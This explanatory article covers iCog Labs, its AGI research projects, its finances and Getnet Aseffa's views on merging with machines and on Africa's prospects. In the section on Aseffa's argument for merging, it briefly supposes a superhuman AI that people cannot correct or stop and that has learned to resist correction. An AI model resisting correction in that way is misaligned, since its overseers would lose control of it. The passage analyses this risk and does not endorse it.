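# iCog Labs and Getnet Aseffa on artificial general intelligence, its benefits and Africa's stake

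## iCog Labs and its stated aim of building AGI

iCog Labs is an artificial intelligence company in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, with a second location in Dubai. The Ethiopian computer scientist Getnet Aseffa and the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded it in 2013. People outside Ethiopia know it mostly for its part in the software of Sophia, a talking humanoid robot from the Hong Kong firm Hanson Robotics. The company has lived mainly on contract work for foreign clients. Its stated aim is much larger: to help build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, not only one kind.

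iCog Labs does the AGI research, but an affiliate has a similar name. GSMA's *AI in Ethiopia* (2025) reports that the affiliate, which trains young Ethiopians in digital skills, has changed its name from iCog-ACC to "iCog".

### How the company began

Aseffa grew up in a poor district of Addis Ababa and repaired cars, radios and computers as a teenager to help support his family. He joined the military for two years because that was a way into the Defence Engineering College, which had computers and a constant internet connection. A friend there pointed him to "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", a Time magazine article on the ideas of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. Aseffa then got hold of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and read it three times in one week. He told this story in Almost Emerging's *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*, an interview from the pandemic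 period that paraphrases most of it but quotes him on getting and reading the book.

The Technological Singularity of the title is a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. Kurzweil expects it by 2045 and thinks humans will merge with that intelligence at that point.

In 2011 Aseffa wrote to Amara Angelica of the website KurzweilAI.net. She sent him material, which he used to prepare public seminars in Addis Ababa on AGI, the Singularity, nanotechnology and self-driving cars. About 700 people came to each one, according to *Four Days at the Frontiers of Ethiopian Futurism* (Goertzel, 2012). Angelica also put Aseffa in touch with Goertzel, who first gave a talk over Skype. In September 2012 Goertzel spent four days in Ethiopia at Aseffa's invitation, to help plan what would be the country's first AI research laboratory.

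Goertzel's main seminar there had an audience of 50 to 70, including some senior officials. Aseffa had deliberately kept it small. Goertzel wrote that nearly everyone was keen on using AI to help with Ethiopian problems, but that they were much less receptive to human-level AGI and the abolition of ageing. He attributed this to religion.

Goertzel also made a business case that October, in KurzweilAI's *AI and Ethiopia* (2012). Competent programmers in Addis Ababa earned around $100 a month, and AI needs only computers, an internet connection and clever people, whereas nanotechnology and biotechnology need expensive laboratories. He saw an opening for a software outsourcing industry. He also thought the move from narrow AI (systems that each do one kind of task) to AGI might even happen in a developing country, though he doubted that the breakthrough would happen in any single place. The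 company later took up both contract work and the aim of building AGI.

The firm opened in 2013 as Addis AI Lab, with $50,000 and four programmers, according to Undark's *In Artificial Intelligence, Young Ethiopians Eye a Fertile Future*. That November, Hruy Tseagye's magazine article *Artificial Intelligence In Addis* reported that it had five research projects and one small commercial one. The research was outsourced to Addis Ababa by the OpenCog project of Goertzel, one of the firm's founders.

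### OpenCog, Hyperon and SingularityNET

OpenCog is an open-source AGI project that began in 2008, when Goertzel and his colleagues published large parts of one of their earlier systems. Its central component, the AtomSpace, stores knowledge as a graph. Nodes represent things or ideas, and links represent the relations between them. A link can join more than two nodes and can also point to another link, so the AtomSpace can hold statements about statements. Separate processes for reasoning, learning and directing attention all read and change this shared store. Its developers hope that these processes will together produce a general intelligence that none of them has alone.

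*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes Hyperon, the redesign of OpenCog, as a ground-up rewrite that keeps the old cognitive theories and aims for greater scale, easier use and cleaner mathematics. Programs in its language, MeTTa, are pieces of the AtomSpace, so a program can in principle inspect and rewrite other programs, or itself. The team lists self-improvement of the code among Hyperon's prospects. Such self-improvement is the mechanism behind an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems improve themselves or build better successors.

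iCog's aim has a direction but no agreed test of progress. In the same paper, Goertzel recalls his early definition of general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He later came to think that intelligence has many dimensions and needs no crisp definition. The team treats the human level as a somewhat arbitrary point along the way and expects that systems centred on large language models will not reach it.

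Goertzel leads SingularityNET, which runs a blockchain-based network for AI services and funds Hyperon. In a company profile from about 2018, Ethiojobs' *About iCog*, iCog describes the network as a marketplace where AI programs can buy services from one another with a digital token. It says that if enough programs traded, the network would organise itself into one large agent. iCog was then building the system with engineers in Russia, Hong Kong and elsewhere.

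### What the company has written about its aim

In *Vision*, an older page on its website, iCog Labs describes its daily work as practical but guided by a "grand vision" of machines that think, learn and create for the good of people in Africa and around the world. The company cites Kurzweil's forecast of AI beyond the human level by the 2040s and states, "We intend to be on the cusp of this intelligence explosion", perhaps even before then.

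On that page, iCog Labs' mission for Africa has two parts. The first is a strong computer science sector, whose software would serve farming, industry, scholarship and "medical and military science". The second is a team of African AI pioneers, along with a promise to "promote the coming age of Technological Singularity in Ethiopia and Africa". The page does not discuss what might go wrong in an intelligence explosion. On its old "about" page, iCog Labs described the mission more mildly, as science and technology for the good of all humanity, and hoped to help Africa "leapfrog" into the future by adopting new technologies without going through the older ones.

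By November 2026 the tone of the iCog Labs home page was quite different. The company described itself as "building beneficial AGI for humanity" and offered "safe, beneficial AI systems for global markets". The page still led with AGI but no longer mentioned Kurzweil and his dates, the intelligence explosion, the Singularity or military science. Africa appeared as the root of a "talent pipeline".

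The date of the change is only roughly clear. The Ethiojobs profile repeats the passage on the intelligence explosion almost word for word, so the company was still using it around 2018. The profile doesn't mention military science, but it also leaves out the rest of the two-part mission, so that omission may mean little. The old vision page was still online in July 2026, perhaps because the company still stands by it or because nobody took it down. Dropping the phrase about military science also doesn't commit the company to avoiding military work.

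"Safe" is the most important addition, but iCog Labs does not explain it on its home page. The word could mean testing before release, human approval of what a system does, or limits on how far a self-modifying program may change itself. The company does not commit to any of these there, and no title in its article list is about the safety of its own systems.

The nearest thing is Tsegaye's (2024) essay *Beyond the Hype*, first published on the media platform Mindplex in October 2024. It calls for checks and balances on artificial superintelligence, involving governments, companies and civil society, and for compulsory teaching about the subject from elementary school. These are recommendations for society at large and do not give iCog's laboratory a method to follow. Some of the essay is also in tension with the vision page. Tsegaye warns against military competition in AI, and against idealists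 who expect a superintelligence to act in humanity's interest and underestimate how hard it is to align its goals with human values.

### How the listed research works

The research projects on the home page include MOSES, OpenPsi and the Hyperon Pattern Miner. Each is meant to be one part of a larger system, and none is an AGI.

MOSES, short for Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search, evolves small computer programs. It starts from a table of inputs and correct outputs and looks for the simplest program that reproduces the outputs. According to iCog Labs' *MOSES* documentation, each candidate program is a tree, and the system picks a reasonably good one as its exemplar, makes random changes to it, scores the results against the table, and repeats the process with whatever scores better.

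In an invented example, a rule decides when to open an irrigation valve. The table has four situations, and the first exemplar is the one-word program "dry", which opens the valve whenever the soil is dry.

| Soil dry? | Rain forecast? | Correct output | "dry" | "dry or rain" | "dry and not rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | shut | open | open | shut |
| yes | no | open | open | open | open |
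| no | yes | shut | shut | open | shut |
| no | no | shut | shut | shut | shut |
| **Rows correct** | | | 3 | 2 | 4 |

One random change makes the program worse, and another makes it perfect. A person could do this by hand with four rows, but with hundreds of inputs there are far too many possible programs to try them all. MOSES narrows the search in two ways. It reduces each program to a standard short form, so that "dry and dry and not rain" counts as the same program as "dry and not rain". It also builds a statistical model of which program parts tend to occur together in the good candidates, and draws new candidates from that model. The result is a rule that a person can read. iCog used MOSES on genetic data in a project on ageing and metabolic disease for the biotechnology company Stevia First. This is useful but narrow AI, because people still choose the table and the question.

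OpenPsi selects a system's next action, following the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. In that theory, an agent has several demands, such as energy or certainty, each with a level at which it is satisfied. Falling short of that level produces an urge, and the agent then favours actions that have met the demand in similar situations. The strongest urge tends to take priority, so a robot with a low battery would break off a conversation to go to its charger. Emotion works through general settings, such as arousal, which change how the agent decides, for instance how long it deliberates before acting.

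How much of this runs on Hyperon is uncertain. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, a contributor named Zewdu reports a working version of only the demand part. This is weak evidence either way, because it may reflect only one person's share of the work and the same page expands the name OpenPsi wrongly. Before the move to Hyperon, an OpenCog developer criticized the emotion part in a 2019 discussion on the project's code site, writing that its concept of emotion "was incorrect" and that the code around it was tangled.

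The Pattern Miner searches the AtomSpace for patterns that are both frequent and surprising. According to iCog Labs' *Hyperon Pattern Miner* documentation, the miner first forms very general patterns with blanks in them, such as "farm X grows Y". It discards those with too few matches, fills in some of the blanks, discards again, and joins the remaining patterns into larger ones. A second stage compares how often each pattern occurs with how often it would occur if its parts were unrelated.

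Suppose that out of 100 farms, 40 grow teff, 30 report leaf rust, and 28 do both. If crop and disease were unrelated, the expected share with both would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The observed share is 0.28, so the pattern's surprisingness is the difference, 0.16. Dividing that by 0.28 gives a normalised score of about 0.57. A pattern with three or more parts can be split in several ways, each with its own estimate. The miner then measures how far the observed share lies from the range between the lowest and highest estimates.

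### The state of the code

OpenCog's GitHub page lists the AtomSpace as "active, stable and supported" as of 2025. It lists MOSES among the "fossils", along with a reasoning system, the rule engine URE, the attention system and the old Sophia code. The developers write that these experiments were "educational and fun, but turned out to be unworkable", and work on them has stopped.

This is bad news for iCog, but the developers exempt as-moses, the later version that iCog started from. That version moves MOSES onto the AtomSpace, and the developers class it as immature but promising. The GitHub page also comes from people who continue the older line of OpenCog, with Linas Vepstas as their contact, while SingularityNET develops Hyperon separately. Hyperon's *About MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search)* still presents MOSES as a current component. The two groups share a past but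 disagree about the algorithm, and each has an interest in defending its own system.

iCog has two newer versions. The first rewrites as-moses in MeTTa. The second, iCog Labs' *MOSES-MORK*, changes more. MORK is a fast engine that keeps the AtomSpace in a computer's working memory, as Hyperon's *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)* explains. In the new design the candidate programs sit inside the AtomSpace as graphs. If a thousand candidates contain "not rain", they can share one copy of it. A change to a program touches only the part around the change, so many machines can search at once. Pattern mining supplies the statistics on which program parts belong together, which would finally make two of iCog's projects work as one system.

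The new design addresses the cause of MOSES's failure if the old code was too slow and too cut off from the rest of the system, but it does not help if evolving program trees cannot find large, useful programs at any speed. The OpenCog developers do not say why MOSES failed. Their documentation describes goals and an architecture but gives no measurements of speed or accuracy.

The Pattern Miner is at a similar stage. OpenCog's *Miner* (2019) shows that the original runs on the URE, which is another of the fossils. iCog describes its own version as a direct port and says the frequency and surprise stages do not yet work together, although the home page presents the miner as finding both frequent and surprising structure. iCog is also rebuilding the abandoned attention system in *metta-attention*. Much of the AGI research therefore consists of moving older designs to a new platform. Hyperon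 needs this engineering, but it is a long way from the cusp of an intelligence explosion.

### Who does the work, and who pays

iCog has made its money from AI work for other companies. In Africanews' *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's artificial intelligence (AI) giant* (September 2018), Aseffa described it as a leading AI outsourcing company. Its clients around that time included Hanson Robotics, the chocolate maker Hershey, which wanted software to predict trends, and the Canadian building-supplies seller BuildDirect, which wanted a customer-service chatbot. Annual turnover in late 2015 was almost €140,000, according to a French press article that Karas-Delcourt translated into English. iCog's programmers had lost hundreds of lines of code to power cuts before they learned to save their work almost every minute. Aseffa told Undark that Google, Facebook and the governments of Russia and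 China were all investing in AI, and "not a hundred thousand dollars like us".

The pandemic badly hurt this business. In January 2026 Addis Fortune reported that the staff had fallen from 154 to 55 and the number of freelancers had halved. The company had four active projects and was turning towards Ethiopian customers. Its product manager, Hiruy Tsegaye, told the paper, "Despite our reputation, we don't have our own product." He said creating one would be the next move.

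| Period | Size of the company | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4 programmers | Undark |
| About 2018 | 21 full-time programmers and engineers, over 30 part-time juniors | Ethiojobs |
| Pandemic period | over 100 programmers | Almost Emerging |
| Before and after the pandemic's impact | 154 employees, then 55 | Addis Fortune |
| November 2026 | over 200 "experts" | iCog Labs |

These figures do not all count the same thing. "Experts", which the home page does not define, might include freelancers, outside partners or the staff of affiliates. The company could also have grown quickly during 2026, but no public source documents a fourfold rise in ten months. The newspaper's figure is the better guide to the number of people on the payroll, because it came with an admission that was unflattering to the company.

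Another profile, Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Catches Fire in Ethiopia*, is of little use here because its independence is in doubt. Its text closely matches a draft titled *Artificial Intelligence Ignites in Ethiopia* in the released files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein.

The home page also lists three products, which are Rejuve.Bio for research on ageing, the media platform Mindplex, and the automated research assistant Qwestor. This does not necessarily contradict the product manager, because OpenCog counts Rejuve.Bio among its own side projects, so iCog may be building some of these products for partners without owning them. Qwestor could be the "next move" Tsegaye had in mind in January. But the home page gives no owners, sales or user numbers for them, and a client's product brings in a fee for the hours worked, not a steady income that could pay for years of AGI research.

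## Getnet Aseffa on machines that surpass humans

In three interviews, given in 2013, in 2018 and during the COVID-19 pandemic, Aseffa discussed where he thinks AGI might lead. He first urged Africans to prepare for the Singularity, then predicted the end of the biological human species, and later argued for merging with machines while hoping that human values would survive the merger.

### What he said and when

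Goertzel wrote in KurzweilAI that after he gave a talk by Skype to an audience in Addis Ababa in 2012, before iCog existed, some of them asked him about the potential risks of superhuman AGI. A photograph with the article shows Aseffa at one of his own seminars, explaining Kurzweil's idea that computing grows exponentially.

In November 2013 Aseffa spoke to Tseagye for Zoma, a monthly magazine in Addis Ababa. He compared the Singularity to the Moon landing, which was science fiction until July 1969, and said that "Africa and Africans should be prepared for it". The comparison is weak, because one wild idea coming true is little evidence that another will. By being prepared he seems to have meant getting Ethiopians to work on AI, and none of the quotations mentions a danger.

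It is also Tseagye, not Aseffa, who defines the Singularity in the Zoma article as a union of human and machine intellect and says that computing capability doubled every 14 months between 1986 and 2007. Tseagye writes as a newcomer who had barely heard of AI, but he appears to be iCog's product manager, whose AI work goes back about 15 years according to Addis Fortune. The article may therefore be less independent than it looks.

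Aseffa's best-known statement appeared in Undark on 30 May 2018. Standing before the skeleton of Lucy, a 3.2-million-year-old human ancestor, in the National Museum of Ethiopia, he said he didn't think "Homo sapiens-type people" would exist in 10 or 20 years. He said the biological species would slowly disappear and "we will become a fully synthetic species". He added, "Perception, memory, emotion, intelligence, dreams — everything that we value now — will not be there". The reporters, Thomas Lewton and Alice McCool, described his remarks with the verb "speculates".

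The forecast is for some time between 2028 and 2038, at least seven years before Kurzweil's date of 2045. "Slowly" also fits badly with a change that might take only a decade. Three months later, Africanews opened its report with robots walking the streets beside humans in 20 years, and its reporter wrote that Aseffa had no doubt about this. That conflicts with the Undark forecast, which would be wrong if humans were still walking the streets in 2038. But the reporter supplied the image of the robots, and Aseffa probably expected something drastic within about 20 years without having a fixed idea of what. iCog was not embarrassed by the prediction. The company reposted the Undark article, and the excerpt on iCog Labs' *The Future* opens with the prediction.

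In the undated pandemic interview in Almost Emerging, Aseffa named religion, culture and family, and what makes people laugh, feel happy or cry. "I want these values to remain whether or not we exist digitally," he said. He probably gave the interview in 2020 or 2021, since it lists his age as 34 and he was 31 in May 2018. Lewton wrote this profile too, so the same journalist reported both Aseffa's bleakest statement and his warmest.

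Aseffa's 2018 forecast and his later hope conflict over emotion. The forecast lists faculties of the mind and the hope lists mostly things that people share, but both involve emotion. A being without emotions has nothing that makes it laugh or cry, so the hope can come true only if that part of the forecast is wrong. He could still hold both views, since a person can expect a loss while hoping to be wrong. Perhaps he meant that a synthetic kind of emotion would replace the present biological one, but he doesn't explain this in either interview.

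Aseffa's statements conflict more deeply over the cause of the loss. In 2018 he expected what we value to vanish as humans became synthetic, but in the later interview he recommends becoming at least partly synthetic as the way to keep people safe. He may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that he came to think there are good and bad ways to merge, since Lewton reports Aseffa's hope that merged humans would stay rooted in human values.

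### The argument for merging

Lewton calls Aseffa a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds. The interview gives Aseffa's argument for merging in a few lines, all paraphrased by Lewton.

| | Step | Support outside the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Technology, including computing, grows exponentially | The 2012 photograph of Aseffa teaching this |
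| Premise | AI will therefore equal and then surpass the human mind | His 2013 quotation on the coming Singularity, which implies it |
| Premise | People could lose control of the machines they made | None |
| Conclusion | It is better to join with advanced AI than to compete with it | His 2018 forecast of a "fully synthetic species", which is a prediction and not advice |

Koba (2022) retells the interview in *Getnet Aseffa, the Ethiopian transhumanist betting on AI for development*, but quotes Lewton's paraphrase about Kurzweil and the Singularity as Aseffa's own words.

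The argument from computing power to intelligence is incomplete, because faster computers don't produce intelligence unless somebody finds the right program. Goertzel told Tseagye in 2013 that knowing which lines of code to write was the whole trick. Still, later developments have favored this premise. Africanews ended its 2018 report with researchers who thought AI would never reach human levels. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there."

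AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It is debatable whether that amounts to equalling the human mind, but Aseffa was closer to being right than the researchers who said machines would never do so.

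The three premises are not enough to support the conclusion, because people have choices besides joining and competing. They could decline to build such a machine, build it more slowly, or solve the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend and value. Aseffa would have to show that these alternatives will fail or that merging is better. Lewton also reports that Aseffa thinks merging is "inevitable". If it is, there is little point in recommending it, though Aseffa could reply that people can still choose how it happens.

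Timing is a bigger problem. If a superhuman AI exists and people cannot correct or stop it, they cannot decide how they will merge with it. It might let them decide, but then they are relying on its goodwill, and an AI with that much goodwill would be fairly safe without merging. So people would need a way to merge before they lose control.

On Kurzweil's timetable, which Goertzel restates in TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, AI reaches the human level by 2029 and becomes massively superhuman by 2045. That would leave 16 years to develop the means. In 2018, Aseffa forecast the change in the human species by 2038 at the latest, which would fall within this period. But an intelligence explosion could make the period much shorter. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science fiction writer and mathematician Vinge quotes I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s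 for expecting one: designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a still better machine.

The best reply on Aseffa's behalf is that AI could speed up the merging too, since a human-level system might do the brain research that people cannot do in time. But people would need some way other than merging to control that system while it did the research. Merging could then only prolong a safe situation that people had already created.

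Even if the means do arrive in time, Aseffa's first premise causes trouble for his conclusion, because only the machine grows exponentially, not the brain. If a merged person's machine part starts out equal to the brain and doubles in capacity every 14 months, the rate Tseagye gave, then after ten years it is about 380 times as large, and the brain supplies roughly a quarter of one per cent of the total. The brain could still steer the machine part, as a driver steers a lorry, but it would have to understand what the machine part was doing. A merged person could keep pace by replacing the brain as well, which leads back to the fully synthetic species of 2018.

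The interview also includes a gentler argument for merging with AI, though it isn't clear whether Aseffa or Lewton makes it. A telescope extends sight and a smartphone extends memory, so merging with AI would continue a long history of extending human abilities with tools. The comparison makes merging seem less strange, but a telescope has no aims and its owner can put it down.

Somebody would also have to make and maintain the connection between brain and machine. If a company did, its customers would depend on it for part of their thinking, and it could change the software, raise the price or end the service. A government might have the same power over its citizens. Aseffa worries a great deal about this kind of power, but his quoted remarks don't connect it with merging.

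He also does not say what would keep human values intact. One possible answer comes from the transhumanist view that the mind is fundamentally information. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes this view and criticizes it as too narrow. If that view is right, a machine could in principle hold a person's love of family as well as a brain does. But copying a value does not protect it from later changes, and a synthetic mind that can rewrite itself could drop any value it no longer wanted.

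Religion is a difficult item on Aseffa's list. Some religious listeners at the 2012 seminar were unenthusiastic about AGI because, as Goertzel understood them, they felt it went against the natural, God-given order. Some technologists with a more flexible view of religion welcomed it. Believers who share that objection would probably refuse to merge, and a plan to preserve their religion by merging would have to allow for their refusal.

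### Knowledge in a few hands

Aseffa also worries about the people who will control AI. Lewton quotes him as saying that if knowledge of AI is "concentrated in only a few small groups", whether governments or companies, "the world will depend on them", and they will decide whether AI does good or harm. He compared technology to a sword that can cut onions or people.

He also said that "everything that humanity values on Earth could easily be eliminated", but didn't say by whom or by what. The remark comes just after Lewton's sentence on the need to democratise access to AI, so it reads most naturally as a warning about misuse, though it could also cover a runaway machine. None of his quotations in the three interviews plainly describes people losing control of an AI system, a fear that appears only in the paraphrase.

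Aseffa had reasons to worry about concentrated power in Ethiopia. Undark cites a 2017 World Wide Web Foundation report which suggested that the country's intelligence services were using machine intelligence to break encryption and identify dissidents. In June 2019 the authorities cut the internet nationwide to stop cheating in national exams. According to an article reposted in iCog Labs' *Articles*, the journalist Abdi Latif Dahir was with Aseffa on the morning of the shutdown, when Aseffa wondered aloud why his laptop would not connect.

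Others around the company shared the concern. Goertzel, Tsegaye, the robot maker David Hanson and two co-authors wrote a petition asking for openness about what AI is used for and how it works. They did not want "small groups" to foist AI on everyone else. iCog also reposted the petition.

Aseffa's remedy is to make the tools open source, so that anyone can read, use and change the code, and to teach people to use them. He trusts that "humanity's cumulative positive attitude" will then prevail. The idea is that most people mean well, so if everyone has the tools, well-meaning users will outnumber the others and no small group can dictate terms. By the time of the interview, iCog had acted on this to some extent by working on OpenCog and teaching over 20,000 young Ethiopians to program and use the internet.

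Sharing code makes sense as an answer to the problem Aseffa described, misuse by a few, because a government or company loses some of its power over people who can run their own systems and check how they work. It is not enough by itself, since shared code is of little use during an internet shutdown.

It does not address loss of control to the AI itself. If a system has learned to resist correction and a thousand groups have each downloaded a copy, none of them can stop its own copy, even if they all mean well, and things can go wrong in a thousand places instead of one. Aseffa is counting on the goodwill of the users, but the problem in this case is the machine's aims. His comparison to a sword has the same limitation, because a sword does only what its holder makes it do.

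Openness could still improve the chances of finding a method of control, because more people could look for faults in the code and some of the students might go on to work on alignment. Aseffa's only proposal for the machine itself is that people merge with it. Merging would make the ownership of AI matter even more, because whoever controlled the technology would have access to people's minds.

### Since the pandemic

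Aseffa has said little publicly about these subjects since then. Koba's July 2022 profile draws on the Almost Emerging interview and Aseffa's LinkedIn page, where he called himself "a futurist, and a rational progressive" who wanted a breakthrough in AI systems' ability to think, learn and create.

Habesha in Tech (2023), a podcast about technologists from Ethiopia and Eritrea, released a two-part conversation in Amharic with Getnet Aseffa on 17 and 20 January. The description of the second part, *የጌትነት አሰፋ የቴክኖሎጂ ጉዞ* ("My Tech Journey with Getnet Aseffa"), lists his career, the struggle for funding, diversity, mentoring and technology for social good. It does not mention the Singularity, merging or the dangers of AI, though he may have discussed them. The warnings about superintelligence that iCog published in 2024 came from Tsegaye.

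Aseffa has made no known statement on any of this in 2025 or 2026. His last known comments on merging and on the dangers of AI are about five or six years old and predate ChatGPT. The earliest date in his forecast about Homo sapiens is now less than two years away, and he has not said publicly whether he still believes the forecast.

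## What Aseffa and iCog Labs say Africa could gain or lose

Aseffa's hopes for Africa depend on it skipping older technologies. "We can leapfrog stages through which the developed countries have gone," he said in the November 2015 interview that Karas-Delcourt translated. He asked when Africa would otherwise catch up. His example was the smartphone, which let many Africans connect to the internet without a computer.

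### The argument for skipping the factory

As countries grew rich, their workers usually moved from farms to factories and then to offices. South Korea, Taiwan and their neighbours took this path in the 1970s and 1980s. In May 2018 Undark reported that Aseffa wanted Ethiopia to skip the factory stage and invest in a high-tech workforce. "We should not start from steam and railways," he said, because others had already done that.

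The reporters give two reasons for this view. Factory work seems unpromising, since the consultancy McKinsey expected automation to displace up to 30 per cent of the world's workers by 2030. AI also seems cheap to start on. "If you have a laptop and a brain you can do AI," Aseffa told them, adding that an internet connection is also needed.

The political economist J.P. Singh, then at the University of Edinburgh, partly agreed. He told Undark that industrial machinery spread slowly and never reached some places, whereas mobile phones are almost everywhere. He warned that political institutions have to catch up after every technological revolution and are often slow to see what is happening.

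The mobile phone is a less encouraging example than it first appears, because it let countries skip copper telephone lines but still needed masts and electricity. According to the World Bank's *Empowering Ethiopians by Laying the Digital Foundations for Economic Growth* (2025), the operator Safaricom had to build 2,500 towers when it entered Ethiopia. A country that skips steam engines on its way to AI still needs power stations.

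A bigger difficulty is that software firms don't employ millions of people with little schooling, as factories did. Ethiopia's current digital strategy, *Digital Ethiopia 2030*, puts adult literacy at 52 per cent. Tsegaye, who is himself part of iCog, makes a similar objection in *A Sceptical Approach to the Future of AI and Emerging Technologies*, pointing out that about 50 people ran WhatsApp, which Facebook bought for $19 billion. He also expects AI to take office jobs as well as factory jobs, which weakens the case for moving straight to office work. In January 2026 Addis Fortune reported that industry experts had warned AI might write code independently within five years. By the end of 2026 AI agents could already do much of this work.

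A high-tech workforce could earn foreign currency and make some Ethiopians rich, but it would do little for most farming families unless the technology also raised their farm income.

### The obstacles, then and now

In 2018 Aseffa blamed the government first. "They think that advanced technologies are a luxury," he told Undark. The state was then encouraging investment in manufacturing. His criticism was a little unfair, because by 2015 the state had put €87 million into a technology park and required 70 per cent of students to take a course in the hard sciences. He was probably complaining about AI and firms like his own, which received no state support in 2015.

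Aseffa was more specific in his September 2018 interview with Africanews. He said iCog had been paying $1,000 or $2,000 for an internet connection too slow for video, though he didn't say for what period. He imagined a child in Gambella, a poor region in the west, who writes a program and wants to sell it across Africa. He said nobody in Ethiopia could value the program, so the child couldn't use it to get a loan or attract an investor. He also said the investment office had no incentives for software developers or exporters because "there is no category" for them. He joked that the foreign rivals he had listed for Undark were investing "a million billion dollars".

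Aseffa expected the new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who has a background in IT, to change things within two or three years. Ethiopia had a nationwide internet shutdown under Abiy in June 2019, but some things did change. The World Bank reports that mobile data costs have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2018. Banks may now accept intellectual property as collateral, and some outsourcing firms qualify for investment incentives. But banks still have to work out what a program is worth, and money remains scarce. GSMA put average funding for an Ethiopian startup at $0.24 million in 2025.

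Ethiopia's government no longer treats AI as a luxury. In *Digital Ethiopia 2030*, it promises to "leapfrog legacy systems", language Aseffa also uses. In October 2026, Abiy told a Russia-Africa summit that Ethiopia was establishing a university of artificial intelligence in Addis Ababa, according to a state news agency report carried in allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

### Food, water and health care first

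For years, Aseffa has faced the objection that Ethiopia has more urgent needs than advanced technology. In 2015 his relatives questioned the value of futuristic technology in a country still fighting poverty. During the pandemic he told Almost Emerging, "Most people don't agree that something like iCog Labs should exist in Ethiopia." The interviewer, Lewton, paraphrased the critics as saying that food, clean water and health care should come first.

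Aseffa replies, also in paraphrase, that the government must invest in these basics but that AI can help with poverty and inequality too. Two of his own sisters died because the family couldn't find basic medicines.

The reply works as long as AI and clinics don't compete for the same money. iCog paid for its classes out of its profits, so they took nothing from the health budget. State support for AI could take money from health care, and Aseffa doesn't say how much he would spend on it or what he would cut. AI also isn't always the best tool. Tsegaye's examples of technology improving African health care include a Ugandan system in which health workers report medicine stocks by text message. That system could have helped a family like Aseffa's, and it needs very little computing.

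In *AI is not Africa's savior*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Okolo (2025) criticizes the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. At a summit session in Kigali in April 2025, she saw a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. The session's sponsors included Google, and she notes that technology companies want to sell AI to African governments. Aseffa's position is milder than the report's because he accepts that the state must also build the basics.

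Okolo also gives a better argument for investing in AI than he does. Serious AI work requires reliable electricity, networks and schools, which would benefit people even if the AI boom collapsed. Her remark that AI was "quite far from being generally intelligent" looks outdated given what models could do by late 2026. But her point about priorities doesn't depend on that remark, because a village needs a water supply however capable its chatbot is.

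### What Tsegaye fears

Aseffa talks mostly about gains. The fullest account of what Africa might lose is Tsegaye's essay, which appeared on iCog's website in October 2019 with a note that he had written it two years earlier. He is a co-founder of the company, according to APRI's podcast page *EP10* (2024), so his views carry some weight there.

Tsegaye warns of abuse of personal data, unemployment and inequality. He thinks African rulers will use AI to rig elections, and that they can use force if anyone finds out. He writes that he knows developers who turned down money from a Latin American government for a system for rigging elections. On inequality, he fears that richer countries will enhance their citizens' minds and bodies and then treat Africans as inferiors, as they have before. He sees two futures for the continent, one in which it gives AI priority and one in which it is a "wasteland".

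Aseffa's forecast on jobs was much too drastic, at least in its timing. Citing the World Bank and others, he said countries such as Ethiopia would lose 88 per cent of their jobs within a decade, assuming a breakthrough in robotics and general AI. *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in August 2026, near the end of that decade, the Bank expected a relatively small immediate effect on Ethiopian jobs. Ethiopia has few jobs that AI can take over, but for the same reason it has few that AI can make more productive.

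The choice between AI and a wasteland also leaves out other outcomes. A country might invest heavily in AI and get little back, or use foreign systems cheaply and do fairly well. If powerful states do intend to abuse advanced AI, training more African programmers will not stop them.

### The education and language projects

iCog and its affiliate can point to several projects as evidence that young Ethiopians are ready for this technology.

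| Project | What it is | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone Can Code | After-school clubs and summer camps | Over 20,000 young people | Almost Emerging, pandemic period |
| Solve IT | Yearly competition to solve local problems with technology | "Thousands" of entrants | Almost Emerging, pandemic period |
| The affiliate's work as a whole | Training and outreach | Over 36,000 people in 17 cities in eight years | GSMA, 2025 |
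| YaNetu | Amharic-speaking teacher on a tablet | 10 programmers, no user figure | Karas-Delcourt, 2015 |
| Leyu | Speech and text data for AI | Five languages to start with | GSMA, 2025 |

The 36,000 people probably include many of the 20,000, so the two numbers shouldn't be added. The two numbers are also not fully independent, because the affiliate did some of the preliminary research for GSMA's report. The state now trains far more people and says its coding programme has certified 1.5 million.

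The sources give the number of people reached but not how many went on to use what they had learned. The best evidence of use is Aseffa's anecdote about a young man in Gambella whose family could not sell its milk. He won a smartphone, learned programming from downloaded videos, and built an app that recorded where the cows were. A driver then used it to plan the shortest route for collecting surplus milk. The story illustrates the value of access to technology, but the app needed little or no AI. A Solve IT team at Mekelle University built something more ambitious, a small prototype of a self-driving tractor, but most Ethiopian farmers have no tractor.

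Leyu addresses the shortage of African-language data for training AI, a problem that foreign companies have less reason to solve. GSMA reports that African languages make up 0.02 per cent of internet content, against 53 per cent for English. Leyu recruits native speakers to record speech or write text in response to prompts. Language experts check the results, and AI developers can get the data through an online marketplace. Contributors and reviewers earn double the minimum wage. In April 2025 GSMA described the first datasets as forthcoming.

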